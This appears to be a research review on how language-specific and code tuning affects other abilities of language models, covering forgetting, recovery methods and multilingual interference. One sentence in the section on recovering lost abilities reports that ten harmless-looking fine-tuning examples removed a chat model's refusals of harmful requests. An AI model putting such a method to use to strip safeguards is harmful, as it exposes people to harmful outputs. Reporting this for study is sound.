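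The developers' own tests were more favourable. Swallow LLM (2026) reports that Qwen3 Swallow 32B beat its base model on every Japanese task except translation into English, where the difference was 0.1 points. The group's standard Japanese tests include JHumanEval, which measures programming from Japanese requests, so that ability appears to have improved too.

According to Swallow LLM, the earlier Japanese version of Llama 3.3 70B lost 14.0 points on JHumanEval but only 0.8 points in mathematics, and it improved on eight of ten Japanese tasks. The model is therefore unlikely to have understood the requests less well. It had probably become worse at writing programs, or at writing them in the form the test required.

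Slides from AIST show that the group's 2026 training mixture for the gpt-oss models included a second version of SwallowCode. The training recipe can matter even between two releases of the same model. Swallow LLM reports that the second version of Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B scored 5.5 points higher on JHumanEval than the first.

### Long programming tasks

Programmers now often use models as agents, which read a codebase, edit files and run tests over many steps. In Ruan and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 17.5 turns per SWE-bench task. An agent has to keep track of earlier results and call its tools in exactly the right form, so tuning could harm it in ways that a test of short functions would miss.

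No published study seems to compare a language-tuned model with its base model on such tasks, but suitable tests exist. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* contains 300 tasks in ten languages, most of them written from scratch by programmers who are native speakers. Kim and colleagues tested six general-purpose models on it, and the strongest, GPT-5.5, passed 63.1% of its attempts. One task is to fit Japanese log messages into a terminal 40 columns wide. Japanese characters, emoji and invisible colour codes take up different numbers of columns, and the model has to handle cases that the instructions don't spell out.

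Tuning for Japanese might even help with tasks like this. For three of the languages, Kim and colleagues gave three models the same tasks with English instructions, and the pass rate never changed by more than 7 points. They conclude that the hard part is working with local text and conventions, whatever language the instructions are in. A model that had learned more about Japanese text could improve on these tasks while getting worse at ordinary programming, so a developer would need to test both.

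### Does tuning on code harm human languages?

Heavy tuning on code can damage other abilities too. Wei, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Control LLM*, trained the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2.6 billion tokens of programming examples. Training all its weights raised the average of four programming scores from 69.1 to 73.3, but lowered MMLU from 72.4 to 43.0. Its score on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 83.4 to 24.4, about the level of guessing. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, so the fall may overstate how much knowledge it lost. A method that keeps the original layers and trains copies beside them improved programming more, to 78.3, and lowered MMLU only to 68.2.

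*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite effect from gentler tuning on code. A model's average on five general tests rose from 68.89 to 71.47 after training on a set of programming instructions at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. That rate is a tenth of the peak rate in Wei and colleagues' procedure, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. Both projects measured general ability with English tests, so they don't show what happened to other languages.

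Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, which had continual pre-training on code. After a correction for guessing, the four models from 3B to 32B forgot the answers to between 5.9% and 8.6% of the questions in a group of language tests. They newly answered 5.3% to 8.9% correctly, so gains and losses roughly balanced, although the 14B model lost more than it gained. On questions about culture, the models forgot 8.8% to 11.7%. Code-heavy training may therefore remove some of the local knowledge that tuning for a language is meant to add.

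Code in a language-tuning mixture might also improve reasoning in the target language, but the evidence is indirect. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 35.8 billion tokens of Chinese, code, mathematics and synthetic exercises, without ordinary English text. With all weights trained, its C-Eval score rose from 48.3 to 59.0. When the model wrote out its reasoning in Chinese before answering, the score rose from 12.8 to 40.2. MMLU fell by only half a point, perhaps because the code, mathematics and exercises were in English and served as a kind of replay. The team did not train a version without code, so we don't know how much the code contributed to either result. They also reported no programming scores for these models.

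## Is the ability lost, or only harder to bring out?

When a score falls after tuning, the model may have lost the ability and need new training on the old material to regain it. Or the model may still have the ability but no longer show it under the test's prompt and scoring, in which case a much smaller repair may be enough.

### A score that fell to zero and came back

The laboratory behind Llama-3-Chinese made a Chinese version of Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI. Cui and Yao (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation*, first trained Mixtral on about 7 billion tokens of Chinese text, using a memory-saving form of LoRA, and then on 5 million Chinese requests and answers. The table shows the model's English test scores at each stage.

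| Test | Mixtral | After Chinese text | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.62 | 0.00 | 55.65 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.88 | 70.38 | 71.53 |
| ARC (science questions) | 66.38 | 67.58 | 67.75 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 86.46 | 85.34 | 85.67 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.69 | 82.00 | 83.11 |

GSM8K is the only one of these tests that requires the model to write out a solution. The scoring program looks for the final answer after a marker of four hash signs. Cui and Yao found that the model's output no longer contained the marker, so the program recorded empty answers. The score of zero therefore doesn't measure how well the model could do the mathematics.

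The paper calls this an initial investigation and doesn't report a score that ignores the marker, which would have shown how many solutions were right. The recovery after instruction tuning suggests that most of the ability had survived, but the 5 million examples could also have taught the model some mathematics again. Llama-3-Chinese, whose GSM8K scores varied widely between laboratories, may have had the same problem.

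Other written tasks showed the same pattern. On LongBench, which tests how well models handle long texts, the code completion score fell from 57.2 to 27.4 and then recovered to 56.1.

But instruction tuning did not repair everything. When Cui and Yao started from Mistral AI's own instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, training on Chinese text lowered its MMLU score from 70.4 to 66.1, and the same instruction tuning as before raised it only to 67.6. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a missing marker can't explain the remaining loss.

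A model can quickly learn an answer format and then use it on the wrong task. In an older experiment, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022, *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*) trained Google's multilingual mT5 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were also "True" or "False". The team then computed the gradient on the same examples with the labels shuffled, which left only the format to learn. This gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the ordinary one at the start of training, but the two had little in common after 400 steps, which shows that the model learned the format of the answers before their content. Wang and colleagues count the language of the text as part of its format, so training on raw text in a new language could have a similar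 effect.

### Basque with and without English

Test prompts often include a few solved examples, and the model has to work out from them what kind of answer to give. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, by Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, examines what tuning does to this ability. It compares two versions of Llama 2 7B, each given 10,000 steps of continual pre-training, one on Basque alone and the other on Basque with 20% English.

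The team also built a test called Copain that doesn't depend on any language. The model gets lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by a list without an answer, and has to infer that it should give the largest number. In other tasks, the right answer is, for example, the median or the only even number. The table also includes the alternatives to English they tried.

| Training | Basque perplexity | Basque multiple-choice tests | Copain |
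|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 7B) | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Basque alone | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| English in the first 1,000 steps only | 3.08 | 35.1 | 42.9 |
| Basque alone, with averaged weights | 2.98 | 34.9 | 42.7 |
| Basque alone, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.0 | 39.6 |
| Basque alone, at a tenth of the learning rate | 8.29 | 27.4 | 29.4 |

The first two tuned models predicted Basque text about equally well, but the one trained on Basque alone did little better on the Basque tests than guessing, which would score 25.6. On Copain, picking an item from each list at random would score about 31, so the model's score of 20 suggests that it often failed to give any item from the list.

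Without English in the training mixture, the Copain score dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, but the models trained with and without English scored similarly on the Basque tests until about step 3,000. Elhady and colleagues therefore also measured the probability each model assigned to the right and wrong answer labels. With English in the mixture, the wrong labels became less probable while the right ones held steady. Without it, both became much less probable at once, and the gap between them stayed small.

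The proposed explanation is that a sudden change of language pushes the weights far from their starting values, which damages the model's ability to use examples, so it can't use what it learns about Basque to answer questions. Including English in the training data makes the change less abrupt. After 1,000 steps, the weights of the model trained only on Basque had moved 15 times as far as those of the model trained on both languages. The run that included English for only the first tenth of training was successful, which fits this explanation well.

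The other main alternative uses no English. After each training step, it pulls the weights most of the way back to where they were:

θ_t = 0.92 θ_{t−1} + 0.08 θ′_t

Here θ_{t−1} stands for the weights before the step and θ′_t for the weights that ordinary training would produce. In Basque this worked about as well as adding English. The formula keeps 8% of every step, which is equivalent to cutting the learning rate to 8% of its value, yet a direct cut to 10% gave far worse results (last row of the table). Those runs were preliminary and may have differed in other ways, or the formula may not describe exactly what the team did. Either way, the size of the weight changes is a less certain cause than the early timing.

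Adding English to the training data also made much less difference for a newer model. Llama 3.1 8B, which already predicted Basque fairly well, scored 41.2 on Copain after training on Basque alone and 42.0 with English added. Adding English did not always prevent a drop, either. When the team tuned Llama 2 7B with English in the mixture, its Copain score still fell to 32.6 for Arabic and 30.8 for Indonesian, about the level of random guessing.

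These experiments don't show whether the Basque-only model had lost the ability to use examples or only its access to that ability. The partial recovery on Copain is consistent with both explanations. A short round of English training at the end would have helped distinguish them, but the team didn't try one.

### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues introduced the term *spurious forgetting* for a fall in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They treat performance as knowledge plus "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

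To test whether an ability is lost or only harder to bring out, researchers invented 200,000 people, so that a model could know about them only from the training data it was given. Each person had a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. The researchers trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

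The team then retrained the damaged model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, and it answered nearly all of them correctly. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so the model must have retained them. Even at the end of the training on new people, the same procedure recovered 96%.

The gradients for the old and new questions initially pointed in opposite directions, so the first training steps mostly undid what the model had learned about answering questions. Freezing the seven lowest layers limited this loss and raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

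In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found both hidden and lasting losses in the same model. They also used invented people, but the answers to all the new facts came from one half of the possible answer words. Training on these facts raised the scores of those words for every similar question, including old questions whose answers were in the other half. Recall of those old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined.

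For each old fact a, they took the change since the start of training in z_a, the list of scores that the model gives to every possible next token, and split it in two:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

The first part, c, is the average change across all old facts of the same type, and v_a is the remaining change specific to one fact. When the researchers subtracted c, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The shared change had hidden the facts without altering what distinguished them from one another, while the individual changes gradually degraded them.

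They found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ordinary text. Removing the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also weakened recall of the new facts.

Tuning on one language could produce a common shift of this kind, because nearly every token the model is trained to predict is in that language. English answers might then become less likely even though the model keeps the knowledge behind them. This is a conjecture, since Palit and colleagues tested facts, not languages.

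### Putting old layers back

Ahuja and Blevins looked for the layers responsible for a loss caused by language training itself. They started from Gemma 3 4B after its joint training on 32 languages. For a chosen group of layers G, they set the weights somewhere between the base model's values and the tuned ones:

θ_G(α) = θ_G(base) + α × (θ_G(tuned) − θ_G(base))

All other layers kept their tuned weights. With α = 1 the group keeps its tuned weights too, and with α = 0 it returns to its original weights. If tuning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.32.

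Restoring the middle 19 of the 34 layers raised accuracy on reading-comprehension questions by 7.7 points, about four fifths of the drop caused by tuning. The researchers then tried restoring blocks of six layers, and layers 10 to 15 (counting from zero) helped comprehension most.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned on 32 languages | Layers 10–15 restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, trained languages | 69.9 | 60.2 | 66.1 |
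| Comprehension, English | 81.3 | 67.4 | 75.4 |
| Comprehension, related third languages | 65.2 | 53.0 | 58.2 |
| Perplexity, trained languages | 10.19 | 7.20 | 7.55 |

English comprehension had fallen by 14 points even though English was one of the 32 languages. Restoring six layers recovered more than half of that loss and kept almost 90% of the improvement in perplexity.

The same edit lowered translation scores by 3.5 points on ChrF, an overlap measure. Restoring layers 5 to 10 instead raised comprehension by 4.1 points and translation by 0.8. Restoring layers 27 to 32 barely affected comprehension but lowered translation by 18.5 points. A developer who picks layers by testing only one ability can therefore damage another.

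In two studies, restoring layers after training worked at least as well as freezing them during training. Ahuja and Blevins also trained a separate model for each of five language families. These models averaged 69.6 in comprehension, so they had lost almost nothing. Freezing layers 10 to 15 during training raised the average to 71.1, and restoring them afterwards raised it to 71.2. In translation, freezing layers 5 to 10 lowered the average from 44.1 to 43.1, whereas restoring them afterwards raised it to 45.2. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) also found that, for mathematics, training all the layers and then resetting some worked better than freezing them first.

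Missing answers lowered some of the translation scores. The model trained on Austronesian languages such as Malay and Cebuano returned nothing for 57.5% of the sentences, or 38.9% in a second run. Restoring layers 27 to 32 cut this to 7.0% and raised its score from 29.7 in the second run to 40.3. The same edit had badly damaged the jointly tuned model.

Gains can be misleading for the same reason. The untuned Gemma scored 22.2 for translating Russian into English but 36.0 for Luxembourgish, although Russian has far more text online. Most likely it often failed to give its translation in the expected format, so part of the large improvement in translation after tuning may have come from better formatting.

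### How to tell the two cases apart

The easiest check is to read the model's answers and score them again with a program that accepts other formats. If many are right, the model still has the ability. If they are wrong, it may still have the ability but need a different prompt or a little training to show it.

If *brief retraining* restores facts that weren't in the retraining data, that is strong evidence that the model still had them. It is weaker evidence for skills, because the model can learn a method from solved problems and apply it to new ones. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, ten harmless-looking examples of identity training reduced Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and a model without any safety training might also learn it from ten examples.

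A fairer test compares how fast the tuned model relearns a skill with how fast a similar model learns it for the first time. If the tuned model relearns mathematics much faster than the other model learns it, it has kept some of the skill. Psychologists have long measured this effect, called savings, in people, and early neural networks showed it too. Developers should also give the base model the same retraining. Harmon and colleagues suggest that base models often need carefully written prompts to show what they know, so instruction tuning can raise a score even when nothing was lost.

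Adding solved examples to the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If five solved problems bring a mathematics score back to its old level, the model almost certainly still had the skill, since five problems are too few to teach it. A score that stays low is weak evidence that the skill is gone, because tuning may have damaged the model's ability to use examples.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat on a series of classification tasks. Its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 with no examples in the prompt, and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five. They restored part of such losses by recording a pattern of internal activity from the original model while it did the task, then adding that pattern to the trained model's activity. They conclude that the new tasks had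 overshadowed the old ability but not overwritten it.

*Scoring answer probabilities* lets the developer test the model without having it write anything. The developer checks whether the right answer is still more probable than the wrong ones, or more probable than before the model learned it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) did this for facts taught one after another through repeated statements. Even when the model could no longer answer any question with a fact, the original statement kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained. In most of these failures, the model gave the newest fact instead.

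This shows that a trace remains, but the model may recognise a sentence and still be unable to use the fact in it. Probabilities are also hard to interpret when the model misinterprets the prompt. The small gap in probability between right and wrong labels in the Basque-only model could mean that it had less knowledge, or that it could no longer connect the letters to what they stood for.

Researchers can check what information a model still holds by training a simple classifier on its internal activity. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found that networks with earlier general training lost almost none of the information such a classifier needs, even when their own outputs got worse. However, the classifier learns from new labelled examples, so its success doesn't mean the network can use the information unaided.

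*Restoring layers* shows where the damaging changes are and whether the new language depends on them. It can't show that the tuned model still had the old ability, because the restored weights also bring back the base model's knowledge. Palit and colleagues' method of removing one direction from each update gives better evidence of that, because such a small edit is unlikely to restore many separate facts.

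A failed attempt to recover an ability doesn't prove that it is gone, because another prompt or longer retraining might have worked. The best evidence for real loss comes from models with no spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, far more than it could absorb, and then tuned it on Spanish. During tuning, they added a penalty for changing the model's earlier predictions and varied its strength. A strong penalty protected English but kept the model from learning the new Spanish text, while a weak one let it learn the text but made its English worse. A model that had seen only 20 tokens per weight could improve in Spanish without getting worse in English.

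## Do languages compete for room in a model, and does size remove the competition?

Marek and colleagues' tiny model had no spare capacity, but ordinary models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. The cleanest way to test whether languages still compete for capacity in these models is to train one on all the languages together from the start, so that later training on one language can't erase an earlier one. If the model is worse in each language than a model of the same size trained on that language alone, the languages are competing.

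Conneau and colleagues (2020) found that adding languages to a model of fixed size improved results at first, especially for languages with little text, and then made them worse. They called this the curse of multilinguality. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained more than 10,000 models on over 250 languages. Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages improved results for languages with little text, at most by as much as adding a third more text in the same language would have. Results for languages with plenty of text consistently got worse.

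The largest of those models had only 45 million weights. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2023), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, had already found that interference was serious in translation models mainly when they were very small relative to their training data. So the curse might be a problem only for small models.

*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) describes three kinds of room that a model could run short of. The first is space in the lists of numbers that represent words. The second is attention heads, the parts of the network that pick out which other words matter for the current one. The third is vocabulary entries, since a fixed number of tokens has to serve every language.

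### What a second language costs

ATLAS, by Longpre and colleagues, is the largest public study of the question. It used 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights and web text in more than 400 languages.

Their Bilingual Transfer Score measures how adding one language affects the learning of another. The team trained a model on a single language for 42 billion tokens and noted its loss. They then trained a model of the same size on equal parts of that language and an added one, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss in the first language. If d_mono is the first number of tokens and d_bi the second:

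score = −(d_bi − 2 × d_mono) / d_mono

Suppose the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens. Half of them are in the measured language, so it has trained on 42 billion tokens of that language, the same number as the monolingual model, and its score is 0. If it needs 100 billion, the score is −(100 − 84)/42 = −0.38. If it needs 63 billion, the score is +0.5, because the added language has replaced some of the text in the measured one. A score of 0 means the added language neither helped nor hurt, but the developer still had to do twice as much training.

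On average, languages interfered with each other. The mean score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script, which by the formula means the bilingual model needed about 12% more text in the measured language than a model trained on that language alone. For pairs that don't share a script, the mean was −0.39, or about 20% more text. English was the most widely helpful language to add, ranking among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it gained less from other languages than they gained from it.

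A vocabulary built for many languages makes training less efficient even when the model trains on only one. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on one language with such a vocabulary. These models needed more computing to reach a given loss than models with a vocabulary built for that language alone, which suggests that vocabulary entries are part of what languages compete for.

To predict the loss in a mixture of languages, the team converts all the text into an equivalent amount in the measured language:

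D_eff = D_t + Σ τ_i D_i + τ_other D_other

D_t is the number of tokens in the measured language, D_i the number in each of up to three important partner languages, and D_other the number in all the rest. Each τ sets how much a token from another language counts relative to one in the measured language. If the measured language is Spanish and τ is 0.1 for Portuguese, 10 billion Portuguese tokens count as 1 billion Spanish ones. Text counts for less each time it is repeated in training.

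Including the terms for other languages raised the formula's R² for predicting the largest models' losses from −0.75 to 0.89. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative R² means the predictions were worse than a constant guess.

### How the cost grows with the number of languages

A second formula describes what happens as a developer adds more languages, all with equal shares of the text:

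L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the measured language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited text. The team fitted the other constants to its results. The first fraction is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the part due to limited text.

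Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Because φ is positive, adding languages increases the part due to size. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies that part by 4^0.11, or about 1.16. Because ψ is negative, adding languages reduces the part due to limited text, as long as the amount of text per language stays the same. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies this part by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95. So languages take up room in the model, but what it learns from one also helps it with others.

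A developer who wants four times as many languages without a higher loss in any of them therefore has to enlarge the model and the data:

weights: 4^(φ/α) ≈ 1.4 times as many

total text: 4^(1 + ψ/β) ≈ 2.74 times as much

With four times as many languages and 2.74 times as much text in total, each language gets 32% less text than before. For twice as many languages, Longpre and colleagues give figures of 1.18 times as many weights and 1.66 times as much total text.

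Training computing is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Covering four times the languages takes 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the tokens, so it takes about 3.8 times the computing. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the computing. A single model therefore saves little computing in training, but the developer has one model to run instead of four.

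According to the formula, going from one language to 50 multiplies the part of the loss due to model size by about 1.54. A model with roughly 2.6 times as many weights would make up for that. The factor is the same for small and large models, but that part of the loss shrinks as the model grows. In a large enough model, the extra loss from sharing becomes too small to matter, although it never reaches zero.

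This fit covers only models with at most 8 billion weights, and many current models are much larger. It also predicts loss, which can improve while test scores get worse. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) offers some support from test scores. It studies models that read text as images, with the amount of text and computing per language held fixed. Scores in the original languages fell on all five tests as the researchers added more languages. A larger model trained on all the languages beat the smaller models trained on fewer languages on every test. Extra size can therefore outweigh the harm from sharing a model among languages, but a large model trained on one language might have done even better.

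### Which languages interfere with Chinese?

Longpre and colleagues use the effect of English on Chinese as their standard example of interference. The gap between this pair's score and that of a helpful pair, Spanish and Portuguese, appeared early in training and stayed about the same. In larger models, the score for English and Chinese moved closer to zero. MIT's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026) contains the full table of scores, with a row for each measured language and a column for each added one.

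A developer who tunes a model for Chinese usually worries about the reverse, how Chinese affects English. The published example doesn't show this, because transfer in one direction hardly predicts transfer in the other (the correlation across all pairs was −0.11). Closely related languages with the same script, such as French and Spanish, had similar scores in both directions, while Chinese and Persian were among the most lopsided pairs.

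A model learns Chinese better alongside Japanese than alongside Spanish. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 684 million weights on 100 billion tokens each, half of them Chinese. In one, nearly all the rest was Spanish, with 0.5% Japanese, and in the other the Spanish and Japanese shares were swapped. The model trained on more Japanese had a clearly lower loss in Chinese. Japanese is not related to Chinese, but it has borrowed many Chinese characters and words.

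Cao and colleagues also measured how much each of six languages contributed to the others. They used the Shapley value, which averages the improvement from adding a language over all possible combinations of the rest. The pattern was almost identical in models with 50 million and 243 million weights, with a correlation of 0.99 even when they left out each language's effect on itself. This fits with Longpre and colleagues' finding that size reduces interference, because the values are relative, so every pair can improve with size while the ranking of the pairs stays the same.

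### Script, family and two conflicting studies

Alastruey and colleagues compared 83 languages in every possible pair. Their score is the change in loss on language A when language B joins the training, relative to the loss of a model trained on A alone:

I = (L_A − L_AB) / L_A

If the loss on a language is 2.0 when the model trains on it alone and 2.2 when a second language is added, the score is −0.10. All but one of the thousands of scores were negative. The exception was Bosnian, which improved slightly when the team added Croatian.

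Alastruey and colleagues, like Longpre and colleagues, found that one language can harm another more than it is harmed in return. Welsh, for instance, did little harm to other languages but was harmed a lot by them. Both teams also found less interference between languages that share a script. But Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a language family improved transfer, whereas Alastruey and colleagues found no general advantage for related languages. Some families, such as Germanic, lost little performance when paired with almost any language, while others, such as Celtic, did worse with most.

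| | ATLAS | Interference Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Languages in the matrix | 38 | 83 |
| Models | 2 billion weights, predicting the next token | Two layers, filling in hidden words |
| Text for each single-language model | 42 billion tokens | 1 million sentences |
| Comparison | Tokens needed to reach the same loss | Loss after training |
| Pairs | Measured for ten languages, estimated for the rest | All measured |
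| Families | Broad, such as Indo-European | Narrow, such as Germanic or Celtic |

Much of the disagreement could come from how each team defined a language family and which pairs it measured. English and Hindi belong to the same family in ATLAS but to different ones in the Interference Matrix. Of the ten languages that Longpre and colleagues paired directly, seven are Indo-European, and Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese each belong to a different family. So every related pair they measured directly was Indo-European. Most of those seven languages are European ones with plenty of good text online, which could explain part of the apparent benefit of relatedness.

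The training schedule may have hidden an effect of language family in the other study, by Alastruey and colleagues. They report the same 10,000 training steps for their models. If the batches were also the same size, each language in a pair got half as much training as it did alone. That would help explain why nearly every score was negative, and it would hurt slow-to-learn languages regardless of which language they were paired with. The models may also have had too few layers to share much between related languages beyond common strings of letters. A model with more layers could also use similarities in grammar.

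The Interference Matrix provides even less evidence about Chinese than about language families. Its small models learned simplified and traditional Chinese, Japanese and Kurdish so poorly that the team excluded these languages from the analysis of scripts and families. For other languages, the small models' interference scores predicted results in larger models. Alastruey and colleagues trained 24-layer models on 20 million sentences per language and tested how well they recognised what a user wanted. Accuracy in Greek was 45.8% for a model trained on Greek alone, 42.7% on average with partner languages that had interfered little in the small models, and 40.2% with those that had interfered a lot.

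Other work suggests that relatedness matters most when a language has little text. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, by He, Benhaim and colleagues, proposed that the loss in a language family depends only on that family's share of the text. The Japanese and Chinese example contradicts this, and so does an experiment in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, by Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues. They trained models on a group of mainly Slavic languages, with either English or Russian as the main language. English helped the other languages as much as Russian did until the main language made up half of the text. From about 60%, when the other languages had little text left, Russian helped slightly more. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss.

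Script probably matters because of shared tokens. Languages in the same alphabet share many tokens, so training on one also trains weights that the other uses. In the models that process text as images, which have no tokens, adding languages in a familiar script hurt performance as much as adding languages in new scripts.

### Too little room or poor text?

Foroutan and colleagues argue that adding languages does not have to hurt. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. In one series, each of these languages had its natural share of the available web text. In the other, the team raised the shares of small languages, so that a language with 1,000 times as much text as another got only about eight times the share. The table shows the loss in English.

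| Other languages | Natural shares | More equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

When each language's share of the training data matched its natural share of online text, adding 375 languages made no difference to English. But most of those languages have very little text online, so the training data still consisted mostly of the same large languages. When the shares were more equal, the loss in English rose by about 1%, although the amount of English text stayed the same. English test scores changed by about a point in both cases, which is within the margin of error.

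This contradicts ATLAS less than it seems to, because Longpre and colleagues gave every language in that study an equal share of the training data. Together, the studies suggest that adding many rare languages does almost no harm if each stays rare, and that the harm grows as they take up more of the training data. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the greater harm under more equal shares mainly to poor text, but their experiment doesn't separate poor text from text that is different from English. It also started at 25 languages, so it can't show the effect of adding the first few.

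Adding English did not harm the other languages either, as long as the amount of text in those languages stayed the same. In models with 1.1 billion weights, the team kept the text in 29 other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English until it made up 60% of the total, and the loss in the other languages hardly changed. When the total was instead fixed at 100 billion tokens, so that adding English also meant removing text in the other languages, their loss began to rise once English made up more than about 40%.

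Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) tested quality more directly in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*. With ordinary web text, a model with 1.3 billion weights averaged 56.3 on six English tests when trained on English alone, and 53.5 when half of the text was French. When the team used high-quality educational text in English together with its French translation, the bilingual model was 2% to 2.5% behind the English one after 30,000 training steps, and within 1% after 200,000.

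Better text and longer training nearly closed the gap at this size, even though the bilingual model was trained on only half as much English. Using translated text probably made this easier than usual, because both halves of the training data contained the same facts. Adding native French text would also require the model to learn about French schools, laws and towns.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data selection, goes further in *ÜberWeb* (2026) and blames most reported interference on poor data. It trained models with 3 billion weights, each on English and one other language. Improving only the English text raised scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9% across all 13. Improving the other language's text as well raised them by 16.9%. These results show that good text in one language can help another, but the experiments compared bilingual models only with each other,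 not with models trained on one language, so they don't show that the competition has gone.

Low-quality text also can't easily explain the results in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*. In its main experiment, each added language increased the total amount of text, but performance at restoring standard spelling was best with two or three languages and about 40% worse with twelve. With the total capped, the decline was 52%. The task is narrow, and a model that writes general text might share more between languages.

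In theory, languages need not take up much room in a model. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space for representing words needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. Real models in the same study still got worse as languages were added, by an amount that depended on data, computing and the test. The proof concerns how much space an ideal model needs, and ordinary training may not find an arrangement that efficient.

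### Chinese alone or with English

In *Curse of bilinguality*, Zhou and Matusevych (2025) compared four models trained only on Chinese with four trained on both Chinese and English. They used 55 tasks similar to those in MultiBLiMP. Most of the 55 pair a grammatical Chinese sentence with an ungrammatical one. The Chinese-only models did consistently better on 12 tasks and the bilingual models on 4, although the bilingual models were mostly larger. The researchers conclude that English often interferes with Chinese.

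The count of 12 to 4 is weaker evidence than it looks. If a win requires all four models in one group to beat all four in the other, the Chinese models won only three tasks and the bilingual models won four. On the other nine of the 12 tasks, one Chinese model, PanGu, failed to beat all the bilingual models, often scoring zero. At least five of the 12 tasks also don't measure correctness. They compare two grammatical sentences, and the score shows only which one the model prefers, such as one with "she" or one with "he" after a word for a female team member.

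More importantly, these were existing models from different developers. They ranged from 0.11 billion to 14 billion weights and differed in design, training method and text, so English is only one of many possible reasons for the differences in their results. Zhou and Matusevych acknowledge that the ideal comparison would change only the training languages.

Two studies with matched models found little or no harm from adding a second language. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small models on simulated children's language input, pairing English with Chinese, Spanish or Dutch. The bilingual models did about as well in their first language as models trained on that language alone, and they learned the second. Seto and colleagues found that a bilingual model scored about 1% lower on Chinese exam questions than a model trained only on high-quality Chinese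 text, but higher than one trained only on English text translated into Chinese. The source of the Chinese text affected those scores more than the presence of English did.

### What does this mean for tuning a finished model?

Even a model with room for two languages can forget one of them, because a training step on Chinese can still raise the loss in English. When Foroutan and colleagues introduced languages in stages, the loss in the earlier languages rose each time new ones joined, then fell again as training continued. The earlier languages were still in the training mixture, whereas a model tuned only on Chinese gets no further training in English.

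Joint training may still help predict which languages a model will get worse at when it is tuned on one. Training a model for every pair of languages would have taken too much compute, so Longpre and colleagues estimated most of their transfer scores by tuning. They tuned separate copies of a model trained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages, each copy on a single language, and tracked the loss in the others. In some of those languages the loss rose immediately, while in others it fell before rising. A statistical model based on these changes, and on how much tuning on each language improved the model in that language, explained 85% of the variation in the measured transfer scores.

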